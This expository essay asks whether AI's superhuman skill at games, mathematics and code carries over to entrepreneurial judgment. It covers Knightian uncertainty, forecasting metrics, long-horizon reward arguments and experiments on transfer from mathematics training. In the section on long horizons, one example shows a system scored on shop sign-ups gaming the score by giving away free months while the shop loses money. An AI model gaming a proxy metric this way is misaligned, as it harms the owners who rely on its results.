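# Does superhuman AI performance in games, mathematics and code carry over to entrepreneurial judgment?

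## The claim and what would count as a test of it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems play chess and Go better than any human, and in 2026 mathematicians and AI companies used them to settle some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In all these fields the rules are fixed and a checker can determine whether a result is right. By contrast, someone deciding whether to start a company has no list of possible moves and may wait years to learn whether the decision was right, and the company changes the market it enters. Economists call the ability to make such decisions entrepreneurial judgment. Management scholars, computer scientists and legal theorists disagree about whether AI systems can acquire it, and about whether they could ever surpass people at it by as much as they do at chess.

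One common answer is that learning systems have a ceiling because they excel only where they can find a pattern that holds in past data and continues to hold when the system is used. Fagan (2022) makes this argument in *The Un-Modeled World*, an essay on machine learning and law, using two conditions for learning from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. There must be a pattern that a machine can observe, and the pattern must recur in a sufficiently similar setting. Fagan argues that if the Go champion Ke Jie changed the rules so that players could capture pieces only at the edges of the board, Ke would easily beat AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, until it had retrained. On this account, entrepreneurs make their living by changing the game in this way.

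The qualification about retraining weakens the claim considerably. It makes the ceiling depend on how fast a system relearns compared with how fast the world changes, and human players have to relearn too.

### Closed-rule domains and how AlphaZero learned

A closed-rule domain is a task whose permitted moves and standard of success are fixed and can be checked. Examples include chess, formal proof in which a computer program verifies each step, and writing software that must pass a given set of tests. Four features of such domains help a learning system. The legal moves are fixed. The definition of success is complete, so a machine can grade an attempt without human help. Attempts are easy to repeat, and the learner can return to an earlier position and try something else.

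AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, used all four. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of the game and no human games to imitate. Its neural network takes in a board position and puts out a probability for each move, **p**, together with a value *v*, an estimate of the final result. Before each move in training, the program plays out 800 simulated continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet visited much. The fixed rules matter at every step here: they rule out illegal moves, generate the position that follows each imagined move, and determine when a game is over. Resetting matters just as much, because every simulation starts afresh from the same position, as if the others had never happened. When the real game ends, the rules supply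 its outcome *z*: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the quantity

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the network's estimate towards the actual outcome. The second pulls its first guess at the move probabilities towards **π**, the probabilities that the search arrived at, so the next search begins from a better guess. The last term only keeps the parameters from growing too large. The program improves by repeating this process, which it can do quickly. In nine hours of chess training, it played 44 million games against itself. It overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours, and the finished version played a 100-game match against Stockfish without losing a game.

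The same procedure worked for Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), calls it surprising that one architecture could handle all three games. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network learned nothing from shogi. The method carried over to tasks with the same four features. AlphaZero is therefore weak evidence about transfer, meaning that training on, or ability at, one kind of task improves performance on another.

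The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, give two of these features as reasons for AlphaZero's success. Chess tightly limits the legal moves, and a program can try a move, see what follows and go back. A founder can't undo a product launch in this way. If the price was wrong, the founder can change it, but customers and competitors have already reacted to the first one. Still, a single company can have both kinds of task. A delivery firm's route planning is close to a closed-rule task, while its decision to enter a new city is not.

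### Entrepreneurial judgment in three parts

The idea of judgment used here comes from the economist Frank Knight, who separated measurable risk from what is now called Knightian uncertainty, in which a situation is one of a kind and has no well-grounded probability. The economist Peter Klein, in *Uncertainty and entrepreneurial judgment during a health crisis*, explains Knight's "judgment" as forward-looking action taken without a formal model or decision rule. To test machines, it helps to divide entrepreneurial judgment into three activities, all done without reliable probabilities: conceiving an opportunity, estimating its prospects, and committing resources and revising those commitments.

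For example, a bicycle mechanic might conceive an opportunity by noticing that food couriers lose a day's pay whenever a bike breaks down, and thinking of renting them bikes by the week, with a replacement within the hour. Estimating the opportunity's prospects means judging how many couriers would pay, how much, and whether a large rental company would copy the idea. The mechanic then commits resources by spending money on a lease and forty bikes. If half the bikes stand idle three months later, the mechanic has to revise that commitment by cutting the price, finding other customers or closing.

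These activities can be separated. *Opportunity or Machine Hallucination?*, in the Journal of Management Studies, describes entrepreneurs who once had to think up a couple of ideas and then work out whether either was a real opportunity. It argues that generative AI has made ideas plentiful, so the hard part is now sorting them. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) study how well large language models (LLMs, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) judge new ventures, and they likewise say that their task isolates evaluation.

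This division is open to an objection. The Strategic Management Society's *Entrepreneurial Judgment and Strategic Entrepreneurship* (2020) warns that the word "opportunity" misleads, because it suggests that the results of an entrepreneur's action exist before any profit or loss has come in. The mechanic's prospects on the first day depend partly on what the mechanic will do in the third month. An outsider who predicts whether somebody else's venture will succeed has a simpler problem than the founder, because the forecast does not alter the result. The division is still usable, but a good score on estimating prospects does not show an ability to run the business.

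### Three versions of the ceiling claim

People who say AI cannot do what entrepreneurs do may mean any of three things, and evidence that refutes one may not refute another.

The in-principle version holds that learning systems can never exercise entrepreneurial judgment. Csaszar and colleagues report the reasoning of its defenders in management theory: a new venture rests on a new theory of what might work, the data that would support the theory do not exist yet, and a system trained on existing text can only recombine what people have already said. One clear case would refute the in-principle version. An AI system would have to conceive a venture, judge it, commit money and adapt, with no person making the decisive choices, and do so well enough that observers would credit a human founder with judgment for the same conduct. Defenders have to fix what counts as "well enough" before the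 test. Otherwise "judgment" can come to mean whatever machines have not yet done, much as people credit the "God of the gaps" with whatever science has yet to explain. *Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* (2026), whose title plays on that phrase, sets out to make the claim falsifiable. Failures can never establish the in-principle version, because the next system might succeed.

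The diminishing-returns version is more modest and easier to test. Barak and Edelman argue that even if someone built an AI system able to form and carry out long-term plans, which they don't rule out, it would not have much of an advantage. They reason that the further ahead anyone looks, the more the outcome depends on large numbers of people who are hard to predict, and that past some point extra processing power stops helping, as it does with weather forecasts. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers and the other run entirely by AI, and expect the AI chief executive to have only a small advantage, if any. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They say that in many fields chance limits how accurate anyone can be, and people are already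 close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

A wide AI margin over skilled people would count against diminishing returns, especially if it persisted as the horizon lengthened from weeks to years. So would steady gains from more capable models on long-horizon tasks. Beating unaided managers would not refute Barak and Edelman's thought experiment, which compares AI systems with people who have AI help. Narayanan and Kapoor admit to some vagueness, since they have not settled how much to allow for minor human failings such as poorly calibrated probabilities.

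The current-systems version is that today's models fall short, which implies nothing about later ones. It would be false if present models matched competent founders or shopkeepers at the same work, so it needs retesting with each new release. Most failures that researchers can observe bear only on this version. If an AI-run shop loses money, for example, that is evidence about one model with one set of tools in one year. If AI systems came to equal a good founder but never got far beyond, the in-principle version would be false and the diminishing-returns version would be true.

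### Superhuman does not mean infallible

Some arguments for a ceiling rest on the fact that nobody can predict the future perfectly. Fagan is right that truly spontaneous events make perfect prediction impossible, but the same limit applies to people, as Fagan acknowledges. A superhuman system only has to beat the best people, and we can't tell from the human record alone how much room there is above them. Scott Alexander uses chess to make this point in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. When a program first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough to give the human the advantage again. Programs can now give away about 2.4 pawns, so the best human play must fall at least that far short of the optimum.

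Other activities leave less room for superhuman performance, and a fair coin toss leaves none. Alexander notes that sports leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep teams even, which makes results harder to predict. Only measurement can settle whether a new company's fate resembles a chess position or a match between two equal teams.

For forecasts expressed as probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score: the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower is better. Suppose that two of ten ventures succeed. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25. One who knows only that about a fifth of such ventures succeed, and says 20% every time, scores

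$$\frac{2 \times (1-0.2)^2 + 8 \times (0-0.2)^2}{10} = 0.16$$

A third forecaster gives 60% to both winners and to one loser, and 10% to the other seven. This scores 0.075, even though one of the three favourites failed. The forecast that scored 0.16 took no insight into any particular venture, so a Brier score means little unless it is compared with a simple baseline on the same questions. Apart from the scale of the outcomes, the formula is also the first term of AlphaZero's training objective. AlphaZero could correct its estimates against tens of millions of finished games, while a founder may see only a handful of ventures through in a lifetime.

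### Keeping the answers out of the test

Asking about past events is the quick way to collect many graded forecasts, but it is unreliable with language models because their training text may contain the answers. A model might rate a start-up founded in 2019 poorly because it identified the company's weaknesses, or because its training text reported the bankruptcy. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) expresses this bias as an extra term in the forecast, γ*L*ε. Here ε is the part of the outcome that information available at the time could not reveal, *L* is how strongly the model has memorised the case, on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ is how much that memory affects the forecast. The bias disappears only if γ or *L* is zero.

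*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) found this problem in models used to forecast the economy from central-bank communication. Modern models had memorized outcomes that were not available to models without such memory. Published training cutoffs are only a rough guide to what a model was trained on. The central-bank text in OLMo-2's training data stopped a year before the official cutoff.

A model with no memory of the outcome can still pick up hints from the test itself. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a 2021 question, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have reached that age in 2026. If a researcher in 2024 kept only questions with known answers, this one could be in the set only because she had died. Selection also distorts questions about companies. Newspapers write less about a firm once it shuts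 down, so questions drawn from later news will tend to skip the failures. Date limits on web searches do not fully remove the hints, because later events affect which pages search engines return.

A prospective test records predictions before anyone can know the outcome. Csaszar and colleagues tested forecasts on 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money towards proposed products. All the projects had launched after the training cutoffs of the models in the study. The researchers collected all the forecasts within 72 hours and deposited them in a public archive before the results came in.

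A prospective test requires waiting for outcomes, so researchers favour questions that resolve in weeks or months, while the diminishing-returns version of the claim is mainly about years. A simulated company can compress years into hours, and an invented world has no history for a model to remember. But a designer has to write the payoffs, which makes the test more like a closed-rule domain. No single kind of evidence avoids both problems and also covers the whole of judgment.

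| Kind of evidence | Part of judgment it reaches | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training on games, mathematics and code | None directly; it tests transfer | The new tasks may have checkable answers too |
| Forecasting tournaments | Estimating prospects | Someone else chooses the questions |
| Venture prediction | Estimating prospects | The forecaster does not run the venture |
| Trading | Estimating prospects; committing and revising resources | Fixed menu of assets; replayed markets can leak answers |
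| Simulated companies | Committing and revising resources | A designer wrote the payoffs |
| Real AI-run shops | All three, on a small scale | Few cases, and no reruns |
| Scientific research | Conceiving, when the system picks the problem | Solving a problem that others have stated is closer to a closed-rule task |

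## The theoretical case for a ceiling, and the replies

Economists, management scholars, psychologists and computer scientists have each given reasons to expect a ceiling. Their arguments support different versions of the claim, and several apply to people as much as to machines.

### Knight, Mises and the owner's last word

Frank Knight wanted to explain why profit exists, since competitors should bid away any gain that everyone can foresee. *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning* (Townsend, Hunt and Rady, 2024) reconstructs the answer he gave in 1921. People can insure against a danger they can measure, or hedge it in some other way, but competition will not accurately price one they can't measure, so someone who judges it well can make a profit. Knight distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. People can calculate it from general principles, as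 with a fair die, or count past cases, as a fire insurer does. When there are no similar cases to count, they can only estimate it, and Knight thought most important business decisions were of this kind.

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises made nearly the same distinction. In class probability, we know how often something happens in a whole group but nothing more about any one member. In case probability, we know some of the causes of a single event but not others, and Mises held that we cannot express its likelihood as a number. The Mises Institute's *No Country for Old Probability Theorists* illustrates the difference with champagne. Bottles burst in storage at a predictable rate, so a producer can budget for the breakage, but nobody can use such a rate to decide whether to go into the champagne business.

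Austrian economists now use this to argue that an AI system can exercise derived judgment, which means deciding within limits that an owner has set, but never original judgment, which sets those limits. Their argument has three premises. The first is that entrepreneurs earn profit by making decisions for which no probabilities exist. The second is that a language model produces each word from conditional probabilities learned from its training data, so it deals only with measurable risk. The third is that whoever owns a firm's assets keeps final authority over their use, including the right to dismiss the person or machine that makes the daily decisions. In the lecture *The Economics of AI*, Klein (2026) says that an AI can carry out tasks for an entrepreneur but can never decide whether to be one. Baylor University's *AI and Human Judgment* (2026), which presents Klein's views, adds that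 AI cannot choose the ends it serves or take responsibility for outcomes.

The premise about probabilities confuses a language model's probabilities for the next word with the probabilities of events in the world. If a model advising the bicycle mechanic gives the word "close" a probability of 0.9, it has not estimated a 90% chance that the business will fail. Knowing how a system produces words is also not enough to tell which situations it can handle, and the Mises Institute article acknowledges that people strongly disagree about whether such systems can produce novelty.

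The premise about ownership is true of companies under current law, but it concerns property, not ability. By the same definition, a hired chief executive has only derived judgment, however gifted, while an heir who owns all the shares and ignores the business has original judgment. The Austrian conclusion would still hold if an owner let an AI system make every decision, kept only the right to switch it off, and grew rich. It therefore doesn't show how well AI runs companies.

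*Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* argues that any testable version of the claim that AI can never show entrepreneurial judgment is already "in the process of being falsified". It links judgment to the economist George Stigler's theory of search, in which a buyer keeps collecting price quotes until one more would cost more than it is likely to save. If judgment is search of this kind, a machine can do it, because deciding when to stop is a calculation. An Austrian economist can reply that Stigler's buyer already knows roughly how widely prices vary, whereas the founder of a new kind of business has no known distribution to work from. The link to search is therefore more convincing for sorting familiar kinds of opportunity than for conceiving a new one.

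A more practical reply is to test particular tasks rather than argue about judgment in general. *Are Language Models Intelligent Enough for Entrepreneurial Work?* (2026) does this, following Alan Turing's proposal to assess machine intelligence by performance in language. Its two studies concern the stories that founders tell to win support. A language model blended expert rhetorical strategies competently, and its stories improved measurably when it revised them with guidance from the people they were meant to persuade. Winning support is part of entrepreneurial work, but founders can also pitch bad ventures well, so these results are little evidence of how well a model can estimate a venture's prospects.

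The Austrian argument also depends on an older dispute over whether a one-off event can have a probability. *Single Trial Probability Applications* explains the dispute with a boxing match. The mathematician Richard von Mises, Ludwig's brother, held that probability belongs to a long series of uniform trials, so even the records of many similar fights give no probability for this one. The opposing view treats a probability as a measure of someone's own uncertainty. Forecasts of one-off events can be tested without settling this dispute. If a forecaster says 70% about each of a hundred unrelated events, about seventy of them should happen. If the forecasts also beat a simple baseline, they carry information, whether or not they count as probabilities.

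In *Are the Futures Computable?*, Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025) base their case on four linked problems of Knightian uncertainty, not on ownership or how models produce words. The problems are, roughly, actor ignorance (people lack relevant facts), practical indeterminism (some outcomes are still open), agentic novelty (other people come up with new things) and competitive recursion (rivals react to one another's reactions). Townsend and colleagues argue that parts of these problems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation gives the answer faster than waiting to see what happens.

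That may well be true of many markets, but a founder can't calculate the rival's reaction either. How much a machine could gain depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Townsend and colleagues find three ingredients in Knight's own account of uncertainty: real indeterminism in the world, partial knowledge and subjective beliefs. A system that reads more and forgets less could reduce the part that comes from partial knowledge, but people and machines face real indeterminism equally. Bhide's *Uncertainty and Enterprise* draws attention to evidence about the context that people know is missing. The mechanic can ride to the depot and ask the couriers what they do when a bike breaks down, while an AI adviser needs a telephone or someone to ask on its behalf. These obstacles limit how far machines could pull ahead of people, but they don't put entrepreneurial judgment beyond machines in principle,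 unless people have a way of knowing about the future that does not depend on calculation from past data.

### Beliefs that contradict the data

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg argue that people can originate new knowledge but a system that learns from data cannot. They reason that such a system holds each belief only as strongly as the data support it, while new knowledge, including the idea behind a new kind of business, often starts as a belief that the existing data contradict. They call this gap between belief and evidence "data-belief asymmetry". In their view, people can originate new knowledge because they form a theory about what causes what and use it to decide which experiments to run.

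Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly, and concluded that people never would. The physicist Lord Kelvin called heavier-than-air flying machines impossible. Otto Lilienthal, a German pioneer, died attempting to fly in 1896. In 1903 Samuel Langley failed publicly, and the *New York Times* estimated that success would take between one and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure. Felin and Holweg say that no rational person who weighed this evidence should have believed powered flight was possible. The Wrights believed it anyway, broke the problem down into lift, propulsion and steering, and worked out which data and experiments they needed.

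Felin and Holweg add a thought experiment about a language model in 1633, trained on everything written up to that year. If asked whether Galileo was right that the Earth goes round the Sun, the model would answer no, because far more of the texts put the Earth at the centre.

Felin and Holweg admit that they picked the flight example because the unlikely belief turned out to be right. Many other inventors were just as stubborn but wrong, and the argument gives no way to tell them from the Wrights in advance. The evidence was also less one-sided than LeConte thought. The Wrights studied Lilienthal's notebooks and data, so some of what they needed had already been recorded. LeConte had generalised from the wrong facts, an error that better reasoning from data could have avoided.

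People can also try a project without believing it will work. Suppose an inventor estimates from the evidence that a new glider has a 2% chance of working. A test costs $1,000, and success would be worth $100,000. The test is worth $2,000 on average, so the inventor should run it even while expecting it to fail. A system whose beliefs exactly matched the evidence would likewise have good reason to back some long shots.

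Felin and Holweg's account of language models has held up poorly. They wrote that a model does not reason and cannot solve new problems, but in 2026 AI systems settled open mathematical problems whose solutions appeared in no training text. In a footnote, they allowed that future systems might replicate the kinds of reasoning they had called uniquely human. Their case is therefore about the models of early 2024, though many readers take it as a claim about what machines can do in principle.

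The results in mathematics don't refute one part of the argument, because a proof can be checked on a computer, while a theory about customers has to be tested on customers. Felin and Holweg say that a language model has no access to truth beyond its text, for example through experiments. That is true of a model that only reads, but not of an agent, which is a language model that takes actions through tools and sees the results. With a telescope, the 1633 model could have observed that Venus goes through a full set of phases, which Ptolemy's Earth-centred system rules out. An agent that can change a price and read the next day's sales can likewise discover that its training text was wrong.

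It is harder to say whether such an agent would choose the right experiments. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* examines this with a mathematical model of a market in which every firm lets an AI agent pick its business model. The assumptions favour the agents. Each agent can choose among billions or trillions of business models, and one of the theories it starts with correctly describes the results it will see. But it learns only from the business models it tries, and it plans a limited time ahead. The paper proves that the market settles into a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent predicts the results of its own choices almost perfectly and has no reason to try anything else, even though an untried business model may be better.

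For example, suppose a café's AI manager earns $100 a day from lunches. It estimates that switching to catering instead would have a 10% chance of earning $150 a day and a 90% chance of earning $40, for an average of $51. A thirty-day trial would therefore cost an average of $49 a day, or $1,470 in total. The 10% chance of earning an extra $50 a day afterwards is worth an average of $5 a day, so the café would need another 294 days to recoup the cost. A manager that plans only six months ahead will never try catering, and the café's accounts will not show the mistake if catering would have earned $150.

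A human manager with the same beliefs and the same six-month plan would make the same choice. The paper acknowledges that all-human organisations also fall into such traps. It gives people a special role by assuming that they can notice when their own list of options is incomplete, which it assumes present AI cannot do, and it leaves open whether this difference will last. People may still not use this ability, because managers in the model have no incentive to disturb profits that are already high.

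Felin and Holweg's argument, as it stands, does not apply to agents that experiment, because they can produce data that overturn their own beliefs. These agents may still stop experimenting too soon, but an owner can counter this by making them plan further ahead or by setting aside money for trials. For example, a chain of five hundred cafés could try catering in five of them. An option missing from the catalogue is a harder problem, and the model's result on that point follows from its assumption about people.

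### When experience teaches

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent decades documenting errors of judgment, while the psychologist Gary Klein (unrelated to the economist Peter Klein) studied firefighters and other experts whose quick decisions worked. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that expert intuition should be trusted only when the environment is regular enough for the cues an expert notices to predict what happens, and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players and firefighters meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead mostly do not. Kahneman and Klein also warned that feeling confident in an intuition is no evidence that it is right.

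Applied to AI, the argument for a ceiling is that learning requires regular cues and prompt feedback, and founding a company provides little of either, so a learning system will not become good at it. These premises resemble the two conditions for machine learning that Fagan took from Leslie Valiant, plus a requirement that feedback be quick.

The same premises count against human founders. The mechanic's results come late, and nobody can tell whether the price, the location or a wet summer caused them. Csaszar and colleagues cite decades of research on the limits of managers' foresight, including the political scientist Philip Tetlock's finding that even seasoned experts often predict no better than chance. If founders do have good judgment about new ventures, they must have learned it somewhere, perhaps from years in the trade or from other people's failures, and a machine could learn from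 some of the same sources.

Kahneman and Klein noted that where cues are only weakly related to outcomes, simple statistical formulas tend to beat experts, because people miss faint patterns and apply the ones they find inconsistently. Machines could therefore outperform people in environments that are less regular than chess but not purely random. A model can also learn from the records of thousands of companies, although the results of a ten-year plan that starts today will still take ten years. The records help only if what made companies succeed in the past still does. Kahneman did not conclude from this work that machines have a ceiling. Felin and Holweg quote him as saying in 2018, "I don't see any reason to set limits on what AI can do". He was assuming that there would be enough data, but advocates of a ceiling doubt that there is enough for new ventures.

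### Long horizons and rare rewards

Computer scientists have a more mathematical reason for doubt, which comes from reinforcement learning. Barak and Edelman, whose larger subject is whether people could lose control of AI, consider a system that takes a series of actions and receives a reward only at the end. If each action carries some risk of a dead end, successful runs become exponentially rarer as the series gets longer. With a risk *q* at each step, independent of the other steps, the chance of getting through *H* steps is

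$$P = (1-q)^H$$

If each step carries a 5% risk of ending the attempt, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.95 to the power 100, or about 0.6%. The system would need about 170 full attempts on average to see one success, and more than 28,000 if the task had 200 steps. A chess program can make that many attempts and also learns from its losses, but a business can't fail 28,000 times to produce one useful lesson. On this argument, trial and error alone will not teach a machine to run a company over years.

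The calculation is correct, but the result depends heavily on the 5%.

| Risk of a dead end at each step | Chance of finishing 10 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 82% |

Cutting the risk of failure per step by a factor of ten lets a system complete about ten times as many steps before its chance of success falls by half. The system can do this by making fewer mistakes or by noticing and repairing them. If it recovers from nine out of ten mistakes that would otherwise have been fatal, a 5% risk per step becomes 0.5%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 0.6% to about 61%. Businesses survive many mistakes. The mechanic who sets the rent too high loses some customers and can then lower it, though signing a ten-year lease on the wrong building is closer to a fatal mistake.

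Intermediate rewards also help. If someone divides the 100 steps into ten stages and scores each stage, a system with a 5% risk of failure at each step still completes a stage 60% of the time, so it has plenty of successes to learn from. But it is hard to find a score that tracks the final goal. For example, a system scored on a shop's sign-ups can learn to double them by giving away the first month, while making the shop lose money faster.

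Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, teaches it to predict human text. The model therefore starts with some basic facts about business, such as that a shop needs stock before it opens, instead of acting at random. Barak and Edelman themselves expect powerful systems to come from training on short-term goals such as predicting the next word, even if people later use those systems for long tasks. They doubt, however, that such a system would learn much more on the job. They estimate that a worker takes in about 2 million tokens (word fragments) a year, while training may use a trillion, as much as the worker would take in over half a million years. The model would therefore learn little about the particular firm compared with what it learned in training.

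A program can also train in a simulated company, where it can go back to an earlier day and try something else. Skill gained this way carries over only to the extent that the simulated customers behave like real ones. People learn to run companies by imitating others, taking advice and practising on smaller jobs, not from a single reward at the end of a hundred unaided steps. The horizon argument therefore shows that training on a single final reward will work badly, but it doesn't establish what a system trained in several ways could do.

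Barak and Edelman separately argue for diminishing returns using cognitive scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average man, and chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. But the same figures show chief executives' scores rising with the size of the firm, from about 0.4 standard deviations above average at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 at those with 25 to 249, and then to 0.85. This counts somewhat against the idea that the skill matters less as more people become involved. The scores also cover only the human range, so we can't use them to estimate what a system far outside it would gain.

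### What a small edge is worth

Even if AI gained only a small advantage in estimating prospects, its value would depend on how often someone could use it. Take an event with a true probability of 0.6. A forecaster who knows nothing says 50% and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. One who knows the true probability says 60% and expects

$$0.6 \times (1-0.6)^2 + 0.4 \times (0-0.6)^2 = 0.24$$

Perfect knowledge of the probability thus improves the score by only 0.01. In a forecasting tournament, that difference could easily disappear in the noise.

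Now let the better-informed forecaster bet on such events at even odds, winning or losing an amount equal to the stake. The Kelly stake is the share of capital that makes it grow fastest in the long run. At even odds it is twice the probability minus one, which here comes to 20%. Each win multiplies capital by 1.2 and each loss multiplies it by 0.8, so the average number of doublings per bet is

$$0.6\log_2 1.2 + 0.4\log_2 0.8 \approx 0.029$$

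Repeating the same small advantage over 1,000 independent bets typically produces about 29 doublings, which multiplies capital by 2 to the power 29, or roughly 540 million. Luck still makes the result vary widely, and about two times in three it will lie between 20 and 38 doublings. The Brier gain and the growth per bet both rise roughly with the square of the edge.

Founders make far fewer than a thousand bets. Over five ventures with these odds and stakes, the typical gain is about 11%, and there is a 32% chance of ending up with less than at the start, even when the founder knows the true probability each time. Founders also can't always choose the size of the stake. Opening a shop may take most of someone's savings, and at these odds anyone who repeatedly stakes more than about 39% of their capital will typically see it shrink. Real founders also aren't told that their chance of success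 is 0.6, and someone who wins 60% of the time needs about a hundred bets before their record is clearly distinguishable from coin-flipping.

Thin markets, where few people are willing to trade, also stop winnings from compounding. Starting with $10,000, the typical bettor would end up with more than $5 trillion and would need someone to accept a trillion-dollar bet at even odds. Long before that, the other side would run out of money or change the odds, and the bettor would have no edge once the price reflected the true 60%. If nobody accepts more than $1,000 per bet, a bettor with the same knowledge earns an average of $200 per bet, or about $200,000 over the whole series. That is still a good return on $10,000, but each bet adds the same amount on average, however much the bettor has already won.

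An AI system might get around the shortage of bets by advising or running thousands of firms. It could then see a decision that a founder faces once in a lifetime thousands of times, and learn from every case. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand firms under one system may amount to far fewer than a thousand independent bets.

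## Training experiments: does skill at games, mathematics and code spread to other tasks?

A language model can practise on thousands of games or mathematics problems, but no business can supply that many attempts. If skill from games and mathematics carried over to business, this shortage of practice would matter much less. Researchers can test this directly by training a model on one kind of task and comparing its scores on another kind before and after.

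### Go programs and chess players

The skills of specialised game programs do not transfer to other tasks at all, since a network that reads Go positions cannot interpret a balance sheet. Researchers usually judge these programs by win rates, but *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) points out that win rates give little indication of whether the reasoning would be useful elsewhere. A program with a high win rate can also have weaknesses within the game itself.

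*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that learned to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by exploiting one such gap. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it before KataGo detects the danger. The attacker won 973 of 1,000 games even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions before each move. KataGo's developer then added positions of this kind to its training, and the original attacker lost all 400 games against a new version that searched 600 positions per move. After further training, the attacker could win again. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new variant of the attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, searching 65,536 positions per move, by creating positions that human players can easily handle.

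These attacks partly support Fagan's view that a learned skill fails outside familiar patterns, and they worked without any change to the rules of Go. But another learning program found the weakness, so the attacks don't show that only people can exploit unfamiliar situations. A company that let an AI system set its prices would give its competitors a reason to search for similar weaknesses, perhaps with AI systems of their own.

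People's skill at games, like that of game programs, doesn't carry over well to other tasks. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed research on training in chess, music and working memory. Chess lessons appeared to help children in other school subjects, but the benefit almost disappeared in studies that compared chess students with children who had taken up some other new activity.

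### Training on mathematics

Language models are better candidates for transfer because they use the same network for every task, so training on one task changes the network used for all the others. In training with a verifiable reward, the model writes several answers to the same problem and a program checks each one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. The main alternative is imitation, which trains the model to reproduce worked solutions from a stronger model.

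Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods on Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model not yet trained to follow instructions. Both versions were trained only on mathematics problems. Training with verifiable rewards raised the model's average mathematics score from 27.7% to 53.8%, its score on graduate-level science questions from 42.6% to 57.7%, and its programming score from 29.7% to 40.6%. Training it to imitate the stronger model's full reasoning raised the mathematics average almost as much, to 49.8%, but lowered the programming score to 21.9%. On a test of following instructions exactly, the score fell from 69.2% to 42.3% with imitation but stayed at about 70% with verifiable rewards.

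To summarise such results, Huan and colleagues use a transferability index:

$$\mathrm{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tasks}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics}}$$

The rewarded model scores about 80 on this index for other reasoning tasks, but only about 15 if ACPBench, a test of planning, is left out. On ACPBench, the model's score rose from 10.7% to 65.4% after training. However, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, measured the same untrained model at 54.3% on that test. The 10.7% may therefore reflect how the first team ran the test (for example, the model may have put its answers in the wrong format) more than an inability to plan.

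Cheng and colleagues also trained the Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which already follows instructions, on the same mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on other tasks one often improved while the other got worse.

| Task not used in training | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4% | 47.3% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
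| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4% | 35.3% | 30.5% | 30.8% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2% | 59.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |

The gains for Qwen are smaller than in the 2025 experiment, perhaps partly because its training did not take it as far in mathematics. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose to 33%, compared with 56% in the earlier experiment. The losses are harder to explain this way. Whether mathematics training helps or harms another skill seems to depend on the model as well as the skill, so a model that improves at mathematics will not necessarily improve at planning.

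Cheng and colleagues propose that training mostly changes which strategies a model prefers, so the model gets better at new tasks that require strategies that worked in training and worse at those that require strategies that training suppressed. When they sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions, the number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. However, about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the untrained model's answers to the same question.

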